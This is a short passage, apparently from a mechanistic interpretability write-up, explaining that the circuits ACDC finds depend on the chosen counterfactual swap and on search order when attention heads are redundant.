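The circuit ACDC finds also depends on the counterfactual. ACDC could delete the previous-token head's connection to the induction head under a successor swap, but should keep it under a predecessor swap. Search order matters too when heads are redundant. If either of two heads is enough to produce the model's answer, ACDC can delete whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other.
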